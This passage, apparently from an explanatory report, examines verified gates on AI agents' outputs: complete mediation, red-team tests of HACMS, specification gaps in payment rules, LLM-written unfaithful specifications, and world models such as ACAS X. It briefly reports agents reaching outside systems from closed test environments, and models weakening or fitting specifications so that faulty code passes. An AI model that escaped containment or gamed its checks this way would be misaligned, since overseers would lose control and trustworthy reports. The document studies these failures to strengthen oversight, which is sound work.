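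Random testing of compilers produced a similar pattern. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes Csmith, a program that generates random C programs to test compilers. Over three years, the researchers used it to find more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and compiled others into wrong machine code without warning. One was CompCert, whose developers have proved that its output is equivalent to the source program. CompCert accounted for 11 of the bugs, according to Fonseca and colleagues.

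By early 2011, CompCert's development version was the only compiler that Yang and colleagues could no longer get to produce wrong code, although they had spent about six years of processor time trying. In a passage quoted in *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019), they call it striking that CompCert had no bugs in the middle end, the stage that analyses and optimises a program, when they had found such bugs in all the other compilers.

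Later versions of CompCert still had faults. A reply to Csmith co-author John Regehr's blog post *Trust, But Verify*, apparently written by a CompCert developer, mentions several "nasty missing cases" that Csmith exposed after CompCert gained support for larger integers. In these cases the compiler stopped with an internal error. This inconveniences programmers, but it is the right way for a trusted component to fail, because a compiler that stops produces no faulty gate.

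### Attacks on verified aircraft

Bug studies don't show whether a determined attacker could exploit the bugs that remain. The High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) programme, run by DARPA, the research agency of the United States Department of Defense, tried to find out. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes its design. Researchers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter with formal methods, and Boeing applied the same techniques to the Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can carry two pilots or none. A red team of professional attackers tested the vehicles before the work began and after each of three phases.

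The red team had the source code and the design documents. In its first six weeks it found serious vulnerabilities in every vehicle and showed that it could take control of the quadcopter in flight. Sixteen months later it received a new version with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. The researchers had proved that this version was safe from memory errors, dropped any malformed or unauthenticated message, and eventually acted on every valid message that reached it. After another six weeks, the red team had not broken in. The test excluded physical access and attacks on hardware, and the proofs did not cover jamming, which can prevent messages from arriving.

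Fisher reports a harder test in *DARPA's HACMS Program*. The aircraft's mission computer now ran seL4 with two partitions. One contained the security-critical code, and the other contained Linux and the camera software, both unverified. The red team could run its own programs in the camera partition with full administrator rights but still could not disrupt the aircraft. An AI agent behind a gate is in much the same position as the red team, since it can act freely inside its partition but can affect the outside only through channels that trusted software controls.

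Accounts of the final demonstration differ in tone. DARPA (2025) says that the red team attacked the helicopter in flight, that the two test pilots on board noticed no difference, and that nobody has successfully hacked the system since. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Cyber-defense software in the real world* (2019) reports that the red team attacked through rogue camera software and an infected USB stick, and compromised some subsystems but could not affect safe flight. The red team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), credits the researchers with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack". It also says that vulnerabilities remained at the end, and that the programme had declared some of the vulnerabilities found in the original vehicles out of scope.

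Draper Laboratory's account of HACMS is preferable to DARPA's where they differ, because Draper's job was to find faults and DARPA was reporting on its own success. The two accounts are compatible, though, since a system can have weaknesses that nobody has managed to use to take control of the aircraft. HACMS is good evidence that verified partitions can contain an expert attacker with weeks to work, but it did not test them against an attacker with years, or one who can tamper with the hardware.

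### Every output has to pass the gate

The last layer in the table is the channel through which outputs take effect. It must satisfy **complete mediation**, the security principle that a system must check every access to every object. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder introduced the term in 1975. For the payment gate, this means no order can reach the bank unless the gate has approved it.

The proof of the £10,000 limit covers only orders that arrive at the gate, so it gives no protection against payments made by another route. If the agent finds the bank password in an old email, it can log in and pay the plumber directly. If it can write to the firm's accountant, it can ask her to make the payment from her own terminal. The gate makes no error in either case, because it never receives the order. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that their agents had reached outside systems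 from test environments that were meant to be closed.

Rhodes and Kang (2026) make this dependence explicit in *Proof of Execution*, a company preprint about recording and checking what agents do. They prove that an attacker who produces a valid-looking record of a forbidden action must have forged a digital signature, broken a hash function (which gives each piece of data a short fingerprint), or benefited from a failure in the system's setup. Longer cryptographic keys make the first two harder but don't prevent the third. One of their assumptions is that every lasting change inside the system's declared boundary appears in the record before it takes effect. They argue that the best support for this assumption is to give the credentials for making changes to a single component that acts only on the gate's approval, and they claim no more for their proof than such controls can support. In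 the firm's case, that component, rather than the agent, would hold the only password for the bank account.

A correct proof of complete mediation can also rest on a weak premise. In *Certified Purity for Cognitive Workflow Executors*, another company preprint, McCann (2026) revisits his earlier proof that no action in a certain workflow system can escape its checks. The proof assumed that the programs carrying out each step could not act on the outside world themselves. The system enforced this by inspecting which modules each program declared it used, but a determined programmer could get around the inspection. McCann's new design compiles the programs into a restricted form that has no instructions for acting on the outside world. This is a better basis for a gate because it does not depend on recognising every trick. McCann lists five runtime components that must still be correct, and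 his new proofs are on paper and have not been machine-checked.

### The gate on paper and the gate in service

In *Hallucination as Exploit*, Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026) separate what they can prove about a gate from what they can only measure. Their gate is for agents that read screenshots, documents and web pages. Such an agent may misread an invoice and propose to pay the wrong account, even if nobody gave it a malicious instruction. The gate therefore ignores the agent's own reading. Separate programs examine the page's code, the text in the image and the screen-reader labels, and issue certificates for particular facts, such as "this field contains this account number". Each type of action has a list of facts that need certificates.

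The abstract gate has an invariant, a property that holds at every moment: if an action goes ahead, every fact on its list has an accepted certificate. The invariant follows directly from the gate's definition and holds against any attacker. Zhang and colleagues say that it is not a claim about the whole deployed system. A certificate can be acceptable in form and false in content, the list can lack an important fact, and the software can have a bug that lets an action through unchecked. For an action that the gate ought to stop because some of the facts behind it have no support, they prove that

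P(the gate wrongly allows it) ≤ δ_schema + δ_impl + Σ ε_p

Here δ_schema is the probability that the list omits an important fact, and δ_impl is the probability that a software fault lets the action bypass the gate. For each unsupported fact p on the list, ε_p is the probability that the gate accepts a false certificate for it. Even a perfect proof of the gate's logic would not change any of these probabilities. Suppose an invoice has a false payee and a false amount, and the gate has a 1 in 500 chance of accepting a false certificate for each. If the chance of an omitted fact is 1 in 1,000 and the chance of a bypass is 1 in 10,000, the bound is 0.002 + 0.002 + 0.001 + 0.0001 = 0.0051, or about 1 in 200.

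Tests by Zhang and colleagues show how far the invariant and the deployed system can diverge. In the first round, about 15% of attacks on the certifying programs got past the gate, even though the gate's logic was sound throughout. After four repairs, none of 1,700 attacks in 17 categories succeeded, which puts the success rate for attacks of those kinds below about 0.22% with 95% confidence. The agent carried out no unsafe action in 200 complete tasks, but a sample that small is consistent with a rate of up to 2.67%. These figures depend on the attacks the researchers thought of, and other kinds of attack could succeed more often.

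### Inspecting, duplicating and reusing a small base

A proof still depends on many trusted layers, but the usual argument is that it leaves much less to check. The seL4 project describes its list of assumptions as an advantage because anyone who wants to trust the system can examine a few specific pieces instead of many thousands of lines. People have reviewed its assembly and start-up code by hand, which would be far less convincing for an entire operating system. However, reviewers can miss errors even in a small amount of code. Most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in interface code that typically ran to only a few hundred lines. Its developers had misunderstood how networks and disks behave, and a reviewer with the same misunderstanding would have passed it.

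A firm can also duplicate parts of the trusted base. Two independently written proof checkers are unlikely to share a bug, so requiring both to accept a proof makes a bad one less likely to pass. If each wrongly accepts 1 bad proof in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will accept about 1 in a million. But if half of each checker's errors come from a shared cause, such as a faulty translation of the program into logic, both will accept at least 1 in 2,000. Zhang and colleagues, who use several certifying programs, similarly warn that an attacker who controls everything these programs read can make them all give wrong results at once.

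Reusing a component spreads the work of verification across systems and gives the component more users who may find its faults. HACMS, for example, could build on seL4 without repeating its proof. Fonseca and colleagues found that each of the three systems they studied had its own shim layer, and they recommend building shared, well-documented ones. But a mistake in a shared component can affect every system that uses it. One of the bugs in Chapar came from the surprising behaviour of a standard library for the OCaml language. Other verified systems use the same library, so a single repair would help all of them.

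Engineers can test whatever remains unproved. Fonseca and colleagues built tests aimed only at the specifications, the verification tools and the shim layer, and these tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs they had found. Some simply gave the verifier a program that should fail and checked that it did, which would have exposed the fault that made IronFleet's tools accept everything. The firm could run the same kind of test each morning by sending its gate a £12,000 order with an invalid proof over a test connection, before it lets the agent make any real payments.

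## Does the written rule say what people meant?

A verifier checks only whether an output meets the written specification. If the specification differs from what people intended, the gate can approve an output that its owners would have refused, even when the proof is correct.

Suppose a fraudster posing as a regular supplier emails the firm that uses the payment agent and asks it to update his bank details. A clerk makes the change, which puts the fraudster's account on the list. The agent can then send that account £50,000 in an afternoon, because the £10,000 limit does not apply to listed payees. Or suppose the firm set the limit so that a manager would notice before a large sum reached a stranger. The agent pays an unlisted builder £9,000 at 11.50 p.m. and another £9,000 at 12.10 a.m. The gate approves both payments because each day's total is within the limit.

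The firm can repair both faults by treating any payee whose details have changed in the past month as unlisted, and by applying the limit to every 24-hour period instead of each calendar day. But these repairs close only the gaps that somebody has noticed. Seven payments of £9,000, spaced 25 hours apart, would still send £63,000 to strangers in under a week.

### Rules that are too weak or too strong

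*claimcheck* (Amster, Baker and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard example from programming. Someone asks for a program that sorts a list, and the specification requires the output to be in increasing order: for all positions i < j, out[i] ≤ out[j]. A program that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies this rule, because an empty list has no two positions to compare.

The repair has to tie the output to the input. Requiring the same length is not enough, since [0, 0, 0] is as long as [3, 1, 2]. Requiring the same values is not enough either, since [1, 2] contains the same values as [2, 1, 2]. The full specification has two clauses:

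- For all positions i < j in the output, out[i] ≤ out[j].
- For every value v, count(v, out) = count(v, in).

For a list of numbers, exactly one output satisfies both.

Experts overlook such gaps too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists share. It required every element of the result to be in both lists and allowed no repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy it. The specification should also have required every element that is in both lists to be in the result. An automated test found the fault, and the same evaluation found three mislabelled specifications and two inconsistent ones that human labelling had missed.

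A rule can also be too strong. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a program that must find the first position of a number in a sorted list, or return −1 if the number is absent. A rule that always requires a position in the list is too strong because it rejects the correct answer −1, while one that accepts any position holding the number is too weak. The precondition can be wrong as well. If it assumes that the list has no repeats, the proof doesn't cover lists with repeats.

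Sometimes a request has two meanings. Lahiri's example is "remove duplicates" from [1, 2, 3, 2, 4]. One person might want [1, 2, 3, 4], while another wants every copy of the repeated number removed, leaving [1, 3, 4]. Either reading would make a valid specification. Only the person who asked can settle which is right, so Lahiri considers checking specifications the central bottleneck.

### Eight levels of specification

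Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of specifying safety by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The examples in the last column roughly show how far each approach has progressed.

| Level | Specification | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Common |
| 1 | A pool of people judges the system's safety | Common |
| 2 | A black-box AI interprets rules in ordinary language | Common, for instance in monitors that follow written instructions |
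| 3 | People write formal rules for limited properties | Reached, for instance in spending limits and aircraft software |
| 4 | Formal logic at the top level, with neural networks that recognise human concepts | Early designs, such as the travel contract with AI hotel ratings |
| 5 | AI assembles the rules from parts, and people audit every part | Experiments, mostly on short programs |
| 6 | People write formal rules for comprehensive safety properties | At most for small, closed systems such as the seL4 kernel |
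| 7 | A complete encoding of everything humans might want, in all contexts | Not reached |

Engineers who design automatic controllers already write specifications routinely. A typical rule requires a drone to stay inside a safe region. Specifications become harder to write as a system's work becomes more open-ended.

### A formal rule against harmful advice

Dalrymple and colleagues' hard case is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. A formal version could use a form of rule that appears in the 2026 revision of Dalrymple's thesis, which bounds the probability of harm relative to doing nothing. For advice a to a user u, it might be:

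P(u comes to harm within time T, given advice a) − P(u comes to harm within time T, given no advice) ≤ ε

A rule against harmful advice must be based on both the risk of following the advice and the risk of doing nothing. Removing an appendix carries the risks of surgery, but leaving appendicitis untreated is usually more dangerous. A rule based only on the probability of harm from following the advice could forbid recommending the operation.

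Every term in the formula needs a definition. Someone has to decide whether harm includes lost money, hurt feelings or a missed opportunity, and how to weigh them. Someone also has to choose T, since advice to start smoking does little damage in a week. The probabilities depend on facts about the user. Ibuprofen is reasonable advice for most people with a headache, but bad advice for someone with a stomach ulcer. The probabilities also depend on whether the user follows the advice, misreads it or passes it on to someone else. Dalrymple and colleagues point to existing formal definitions of harm and causation, but accept that neither is easy to formalise in general and that people disagree about borderline cases of harm.

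They also consider a rule that forbids advice the chatbot "believes" to be harmful. This rule needs a less detailed model of the world, but also a reliable way to extract a neural network's beliefs. It would also permit dangerous advice if the chatbot did not know the advice was dangerous.

### Optimising against a proxy

Because "harm" is hard to define, a designer may use a proxy, something easier to measure that usually accompanies harm. For a chatbot, this might be a list of forbidden phrases. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a proxy can match people's judgement well in normal situations but stop matching it once a system optimises for the proxy. This is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who introduced the idea in 1975.

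Optimisation widens the gap between the written rule and what people meant. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the payment plans that would pass the gate defeats the rule's purpose, for instance by splitting a large sum over midnight to avoid the limit. An agent that submits the first passing plan it thinks of will submit such a plan about once in 1,000 times. Another agent draws up n passing plans and submits the one that settles the most debt soonest. If plans that avoid the limit always win that comparison, and the plans are independent, the probability that this agent submits one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is about 10% for 100 plans and 63% for 1,000, even though the rule is the same and the agent need not intend to cheat.

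When a specification is weak, models sometimes satisfy it with a trivial program. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025) found this in *A benchmark for vericoding*, where they had models write programs and proofs for given specifications, then inspected a small random sample of the successes by hand. About 9% of the specifications in the sample were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations of the original task.

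A specification is more likely to miss what people meant if the AI also writes it. Amster and colleagues note that a model rewarded for verified code will learn to weaken its specifications unless something prevents it. AlphaVerus, a 2025 system for training such models, therefore tests each specification by trying to satisfy it with a trivial program.

Learning the rule from people's past decisions doesn't remove the problem. If the firm's managers have always refused large payments at night, the records may fit a rule about size, a rule about the hour or a rule about both. Dalrymple and colleagues cite results showing that, for most kinds of data, even an unlimited amount is not enough to identify a single underlying set of preferences.

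### How often AI writes an unfaithful specification

Agarwal and colleagues asked six models to write formal specifications for 581 programming-contest problems stated in English. They tested each specification on valid and invalid inputs, and on right and wrong answers. Many of the tests came from "hacks", inputs that contestants had devised to break one another's programs. A specification counted as faithful only if it classified every test correctly.

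The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, succeeded on 77.8% of the problems, compared with 57.8% for GPT-5.3-Codex and 51.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Three open models scored between 21.5% and 25.5%, partly because many of their specifications did not compile. For almost one problem in five, GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a specification that accepted everything it should have, but also accepted an invalid input or a wrong answer. A gate using such a specification would look fine in ordinary use because it would not block valid outputs.

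These models date from early 2026 and newer ones may do better, but skill at programming is not enough to write correct specifications. Agarwal and colleagues looked at 187 problems for which GPT-5.3-Codex had written a wrong specification, and the model solved 153 of them when asked for an ordinary program. The success rates are, if anything, too high, because a specification can pass every test and still be wrong.

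*Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines a riskier case, in which the model sees both the written requirement and a program that may be faulty. Of the study's 1,403 C programs, 903 gave wrong answers, and a faithful specification should make verification fail on every one of those. For each of three models, the researchers could classify the specification as faithful for only about a quarter of the faulty programs.

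Most of the other specifications didn't compile, failed for the wrong reason or couldn't be classified. The most dangerous ones let a faulty program pass verification, which happened with 83 of the 903 programs for GPT-5.4-mini, 69 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and 33 for GPT-5.5. In 111 of these 185 cases, the model had fitted the specification to the faulty code. In the other 74, the specification was too weak. The researchers classified specifications by running test cases, and the results agreed only moderately with human analysis of a sample. They also left 303 of GPT-5.5's specifications unclassified, so its true share of faithful ones may be higher than a quarter.

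One reason to fit the rule to the code is to make the proof easier. Wang and colleagues give the example of a program that counts the cells in a diamond-shaped grid of order n. When GPT-5.5 saw only the code, it copied the program's formula, 2n(n − 1) + 1, into the specification, and the proof succeeded immediately. When it also saw the requirement, it defined the shape step by step, as the requirement did, and the verifier could not complete the proof. The formula is correct in this case, but the proof would also have succeeded with a wrong formula copied from the code, because it would show only that the program matches its own formula.

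Wang and colleagues also let the models revise their specifications after feedback from the verifier and an AI judge. This and a separate first step, in which the model read only the requirement, together raised the success rate on faulty programs from 25.0% to 29.5%. GPT-5.5 did best after the first revision and then got worse. A failed proof may mean that the program is faulty, but a model that treats the failure as a sign that the specification is wrong will revise a correct specification until the faulty program passes.

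### Formal statements of mathematics

Mathematicians meet the same problem when they translate a theorem into a language such as Lean. Fermat's Last Theorem is the claim that for every whole number n greater than 2, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. If a translator wrote "for some n" instead of "for every n", an AI could prove the result with n = 4, a case that Fermat settled. The checker would rightly accept the proof, and only someone who read the statement closely would notice that the theorem was different.

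Amster and colleagues planted errors of this kind in formal versions of problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, and combined them with a set of short verified programs. All 182 mismatched pairs of requirement and program specification still passed verification. The researchers then asked an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, whether each formal version matched its English original. Its score was the average of the share of faithful versions it accepted and the share of unfaithful ones it rejected. When the judge saw both texts side by side, it scored between 80% and 84%, depending on the formal language.

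The claimcheck tool uses one model to translate the formal version back into English without seeing the original, and a second model to compare the two English texts. This raised the scores to between 88% and 93%. The first model doesn't see the original because someone who has just read "sort a list" expects the formal version to describe sorting, and may see what isn't there. When the researchers let the first model see the original, the share of errors that the second model caught fell by 6 to 9 percentage points.

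Most of the gain in claimcheck's average came from fewer false alarms. This matters for a gate because, on Lean statements, claimcheck caught 88.4% of the unfaithful versions, while a single judge with the same list of harmless rewordings caught 95.9%. Many of the planted errors were plain negations, which are easier to spot than a missing condition. In *Mathesis*, a 2025 study that Amster and colleagues cite, translating back did worse than direct comparison on errors that models had made themselves.

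AI judges also miss some errors in models' own work. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications, it approved 49 of the 191 that Agarwal and colleagues' tests had shown to be wrong. In *Bridging Natural Language and Interactive What-If Interfaces via LLM-Generated Declarative Specifications* (2026), AI judges agreed with the majority of three human annotators on 64% of 405 cases and reported too many errors. An AI judge with this record can help decide which rules people should read first, but it should not make the final decision.

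### How well people read formal rules

Many researchers recommend formal rules partly because people can read them. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, found 25 papers that made such claims about one family of formal languages, and none had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors. They then ran an experiment with 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 rules for a robot team playing capture the flag and decided, for each one, whether every plan that obeyed it would win.

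The participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the rules were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50%. When a rule allowed the team to lose, participants were wrong more often than right, and they were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Familiarity with formal methods helped somewhat, but rewriting the formulas as English text or decision trees made no significant difference. The participants had only brief training and no stake in the robots, so a manager who spends a day on her own firm's payment rule may well do better. Still, her signature under a formal rule is weak evidence that she understood it.

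People seem to do better with concrete cases. Lahiri reports a study of TiCoder, a tool that finds inputs for which several candidate programs give different results and asks the user which result is right. For a program that finds the elements two lists share, it might ask whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2]. Fifteen professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with the tool and 40% without it. The study was small and tested programs instead of formal rules, but the method can also be used for rules. A manager doesn't need to read formal logic to say whether the agent may pay a stranger £9,000 just before midnight and another £9,000 just after.

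### Making the gap smaller

Dalrymple and colleagues respond to the specification problem by arguing that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the system should do, if only as a training target. This is a fair answer to people who prefer another training method. It is less persuasive to people who prefer human review, since an employee can refuse a suspicious payment without a formal definition of suspicion.

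Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest conservative rules, which are sufficient for safety but stricter than necessary. The firm could let the agent pay only accounts that two managers have confirmed by telephone, with a monthly cap for each. This would remove most of the fraudster's options, but would also leave the plumber unpaid in an emergency. Narrow rules work best where the purpose is narrow. Their examples include a computer that nobody can log into without the right credentials and a DNA synthesiser that cannot make certain pathogens.

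Another option is to write the rule for the whole system. Engineers can require a car to keep its distance from whatever is in the road, even though nobody can write a formula for "this image contains a pedestrian". Likewise, the firm can avoid defining a genuine invoice by requiring every payment to match a purchase order and a delivery note that other employees have entered. The £2,000 payment on the forged invoice would have failed this test, because nobody had ordered anything.

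AI can also search for cases where a rule gives the wrong answer or two proposed rules disagree. Lahiri describes a simple automatic version, which alters a correct answer and checks that the specification rejects the result. If the correct output is [1, 2, 3] and the altered one is an empty list, the faulty sorting rule accepts both, which reveals the fault. *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* (2026) proposes rejecting weak specifications before anyone writes a program to satisfy them. But a model that has misread the request may repeat the mistake in its tests. Agarwal and colleagues found that the contestants' hacks exposed errors that the official tests had missed, and they cite evidence that language models struggle to find counterexamples to almost correct programs.

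So people have to review the specification. A gate replaces human judgement about whether each payment obeys the rule, but it relies more heavily on human judgement about whether the rule is right, because the rule now governs every payment. An employee who misjudges an invoice loses the firm one payment, whereas a mistake in the rule lets through every payment of the same kind until somebody notices. However, managers can spend a week testing a page of rules on hundreds of unusual cases, which they could never do for each of 500 payments a day.

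People also have to agree on the rule. The 2026 thesis treats the choice of acceptable risk as a social question and calls for ways to let the people affected deliberate about it. Even in one firm, the accountant may want a limit of £2,000 while the site manager, who has to deal with burst pipes, wants £20,000. The gate can enforce either limit, but they can't use a proof to decide between them.

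## What can a proof say about the physical and social world?

Suppose the firm also lets an AI agent run the fans in its server room, where the computers fail if the air reaches 55°C. A command like "fans at 40%" doesn't include a temperature, so a gate that enforces a temperature limit needs a world model to predict what temperatures could result, just as the payment gate needed one for bank fees.

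Dalrymple and colleagues require a world model to be detailed enough to express the rule and to cover every future effect relevant to it. For the server room, the model must cover the air temperature and whatever influences it. For a rule against harming people, it must cover far more, as the example of harmful advice showed.

### Levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues rank kinds of world models by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The last column applies their levels to the server room.

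| Level | World model | In the server room |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, so assumptions stay hidden in the training data | An agent trained on past cooling records |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can read | A neural network that predicts the temperature |
| 2 | A learned system that proposes models of cause and effect, which people test against known science | A system that proposes heat equations and gives enough weight to the textbook ones |
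| 3 | Models of cause and effect that experts have fully audited | Heat equations that engineers have read line by line |
| 4 | Models with a proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics | Equations that provably never understate the heat |
| 5 | None, because the rule must hold in every possible world | "The fan speed never exceeds 100%" |

Level 5 provides the most safety but suits few rules, because it requires a rule to hold in every possible world. For example, no limit on a room's temperature could meet this requirement, since the room catches fire in some possible worlds.

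Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers and self-driving cars. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that handwritten models will work for the world economy or a sensitive ecosystem, where a machine would have to learn at least part of the model from data. Many learned models make wrong predictions with high confidence in new situations. Level 4 avoids this problem but would require an immense amount of computation. One system can combine several levels, with a rigorous model of its sensors and a weaker one of the people around it.

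People are especially hard to model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both readable and highly accurate. They suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the rule to hold in each case. The server-room model then doesn't have to predict whether a technician will leave the door open, but the gate can approve a command only if the room stays cool either way.

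### Sound overapproximation

A world model is a **sound overapproximation** if it allows everything that can really happen, even if it also allows some things that can't. Let R(s, a) be the set of outcomes that can really follow action a in situation s, and M(s, a) the set that the model allows. The definition requires R(s, a) ⊆ M(s, a) for every situation and action the model covers, so if every outcome in M(s, a) satisfies the rule, every outcome in R(s, a) does too.

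*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by Dalrymple's co-author Nora Ammann, gives the example of a model that predicts only that a temperature will be less than 50 degrees. Suppose this holds for the server room whenever the fans run at 40% or more and the outside air is no warmer than 30°C. The gate can approve "fans at 40%" because 50°C is below the limit of 55°C. If the computers failed at 45°C instead, the gate would have to refuse the command, even on a day when the room would reach only 31°C. A looser model is easier to get right but makes the gate block more harmless outputs.

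We can assign probabilities to only some unknowns. Suppose the risk of overheating on a given day is 0.1% with the door closed and 0.4% with it open, and nobody can estimate how often technicians leave it open. Ammann wants models to leave such probabilities unspecified rather than include a guess. The gate can then guarantee only that the risk is at most 0.4%.

A model can be accurate enough for practical use without being a sound overapproximation. Ammann describes a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. The contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat was the hardest part to model, and the engineers approximated it with three extra springs. The robot could beat most human players, but nobody had proved a limit on the approximation's error. A gate would need such a limit, because a model that is nearly always close can still be badly wrong about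 a dangerous command.

### Errors over many steps

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for a model that may be wrong. Suppose people have reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and the AI's plan provably satisfies the rule for n steps relative to the model. The plan then satisfies the rule in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.0001, or one error in 10,000 steps, the guarantee weakens as follows:

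| Steps | Guaranteed probability of keeping to the rule |
|---|---|
| 100 | 99.0% |
| 1,000 | 90.5% |
| 10,000 | 36.8% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% |

An agent that acts once a second takes 10,000 steps in less than three hours. To keep the guarantee at 99% for that long, ε would have to be about one in a million.

The formula gives a lower limit on the chance that the agent keeps the rule, so over 10,000 steps the agent may break it much less than 63% of the time. An error in the model doesn't always break the rule. If the server room reaches 51°C, for example, the model is wrong but the computers are fine. The formula also assumes that the chance of an error stays at or below ε however the earlier steps turned out. If ε limits only each step's chance of error taken by itself, the guarantee falls to 1 − nε, which is zero after 10,000 steps.

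Verifying the agent for only 100 steps at a time gives a 99% guarantee for each period, but the guarantee across a hundred consecutive periods is still 37% unless something improves between them. Shorter periods help because engineers can measure the room again and correct the model between periods, and because predictions about the near future are usually more accurate. If this reduces ε to one in a million, the guarantee for all 10,000 steps rises to 99%. A runtime monitor can also reveal that the model has started to fail.

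Ammann disagrees with critics who think short-term guarantees are useless in practice. Ammann argues that a complex controller may only need a proof that, for at least the next two steps, it will keep the system in a state from which a simpler controller can recover. Someone must still establish that the simpler controller can do so, which again requires a world model. Short-term guarantees also leave out delayed harm. For example, a fan speed may keep the room cool for the next hour but wear out the bearings within a month.

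### The ACAS X aircraft system

Researchers have applied this method to ACAS X, a system that the United States Federal Aviation Administration was developing to prevent mid-air collisions. When another aircraft comes too close, ACAS X tells the pilot to change or hold vertical speed. It chooses among 16 such instructions, called advisories, using a huge table of scores. A computer produced the table by optimising against a probabilistic model of how aircraft move, with a large penalty for a near collision and a small one for disturbing the pilot.

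Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, describe how they checked this table together with the system's developers. Their specification was short: the other aircraft, called the intruder, must never be within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time. Their world model contained the equations of motion and several assumptions:

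- The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed, and the pilot's own aircraft does not turn.
- The system knows the positions and speeds of both aircraft exactly.
- The pilot starts to obey most advisories within 5 seconds and accelerates towards the advised vertical speed at a quarter of the acceleration of gravity or more.

They used these assumptions to work out a **safe region** for each advisory, which is the set of positions and speeds from which obeying the advisory always prevents a near collision. Suppose two aircraft fly level at the same altitude, straight towards each other, and the distance between them shrinks by 800 feet per second. The system advises one pilot to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, and she reacts at once. At the minimum acceleration, her aircraft takes about 5.6 seconds to rise 100 feet. The advisory is safe only if the two aircraft are at least about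 4,950 feet apart when she receives it. If she flies level for 5 seconds before reacting, she needs another 4,000 feet.

The researchers used a theorem prover to prove that these regions are correct. As *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates it, the theorem is that no near collision follows if the aircraft start in a safe region and every new advisory passes the safe-region test. This holds however many times the system keeps or replaces its advisory. The theorem covers infinitely many flight paths, because the pilot may climb harder than the advisory requires. The proof took hundreds of hours of human work, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which presents a way to derive the formula for a safe region automatically.

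The theorem is about the safe regions, so the researchers still had to compare the table's advisories with them. They checked all but one rarely used type of advisory at 648,591,384,375 points in the table. For a pilot who reacts after 3 seconds, the table's advisory failed the test at 15.2 billion points (2.3%) where another advisory would have passed. The remaining 97.7% include points where no advisory passes, for instance because the aircraft are already too close.

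In one counterexample, the pilot is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute. The intruder is 1,200 feet above her, descending at the same rate, and 4,000 feet away horizontally, closing at 180 feet per second. If both aircraft carried on, they would pass through the same altitude after 12 seconds, while still well apart horizontally. But the table's advisory is not to climb, so she levels off about 155 feet above her starting altitude, and 22 seconds after the advisory the intruder passes about 67 feet below her. The researchers traced the fault mainly to a poor estimate of the horizontal timing, which the developers set out to improve.

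In another counterexample, the table issues no advisory even though an intruder 150 feet away horizontally is descending from 1,000 feet above. If the pilot happens to climb during the next second, even the strongest descent the system can then advise comes too late.

Many of the counterexamples were false alarms, because ACAS X can correct an advisory later. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) therefore proves a second theorem that allows for one later correction. The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on how quickly and sharply the pilot was assumed to react. The paper also reports that, through simulation, the developers had independently found one such fault, in which an advisory not to climb caused the near collision. But formal methods allowed the researchers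 to check every point in the table, which took about eight days on 480 processor cores.

Jeannin and colleagues describe this comparison as a thorough test rather than a verification of ACAS X. In flight, the system interpolates between the points in the table, and the best-scoring advisory at an in-between position may differ from the advisory at every surrounding point.

The world model also overapproximated the pilot's response, allowing any acceleration above the minimum, but reduced the intruder's motion to a single straight path. The theorem doesn't apply if a real intruder turns or if the pilot ignores the advisory. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after air traffic control and TCAS, the predecessor of ACAS X, gave conflicting advice.

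Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021) later relaxed the assumption about the intruder in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, which treats the encounter as a game in which the two pilots make independent decisions. They found conditions under which the pilot always has some manoeuvre that prevents a collision, whatever the intruder does within set limits. The limits are necessary because no strategy can guarantee escape from a more agile aircraft. The new theorems also require more of the pilot, who has to choose the right manoeuvre.

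Jeannin and colleagues suggested in 2015 that ACAS X could test each advisory against the safe regions during flight and replace any that failed. This would turn their theorem into a verified gate for the table's output.

### Objections to world models

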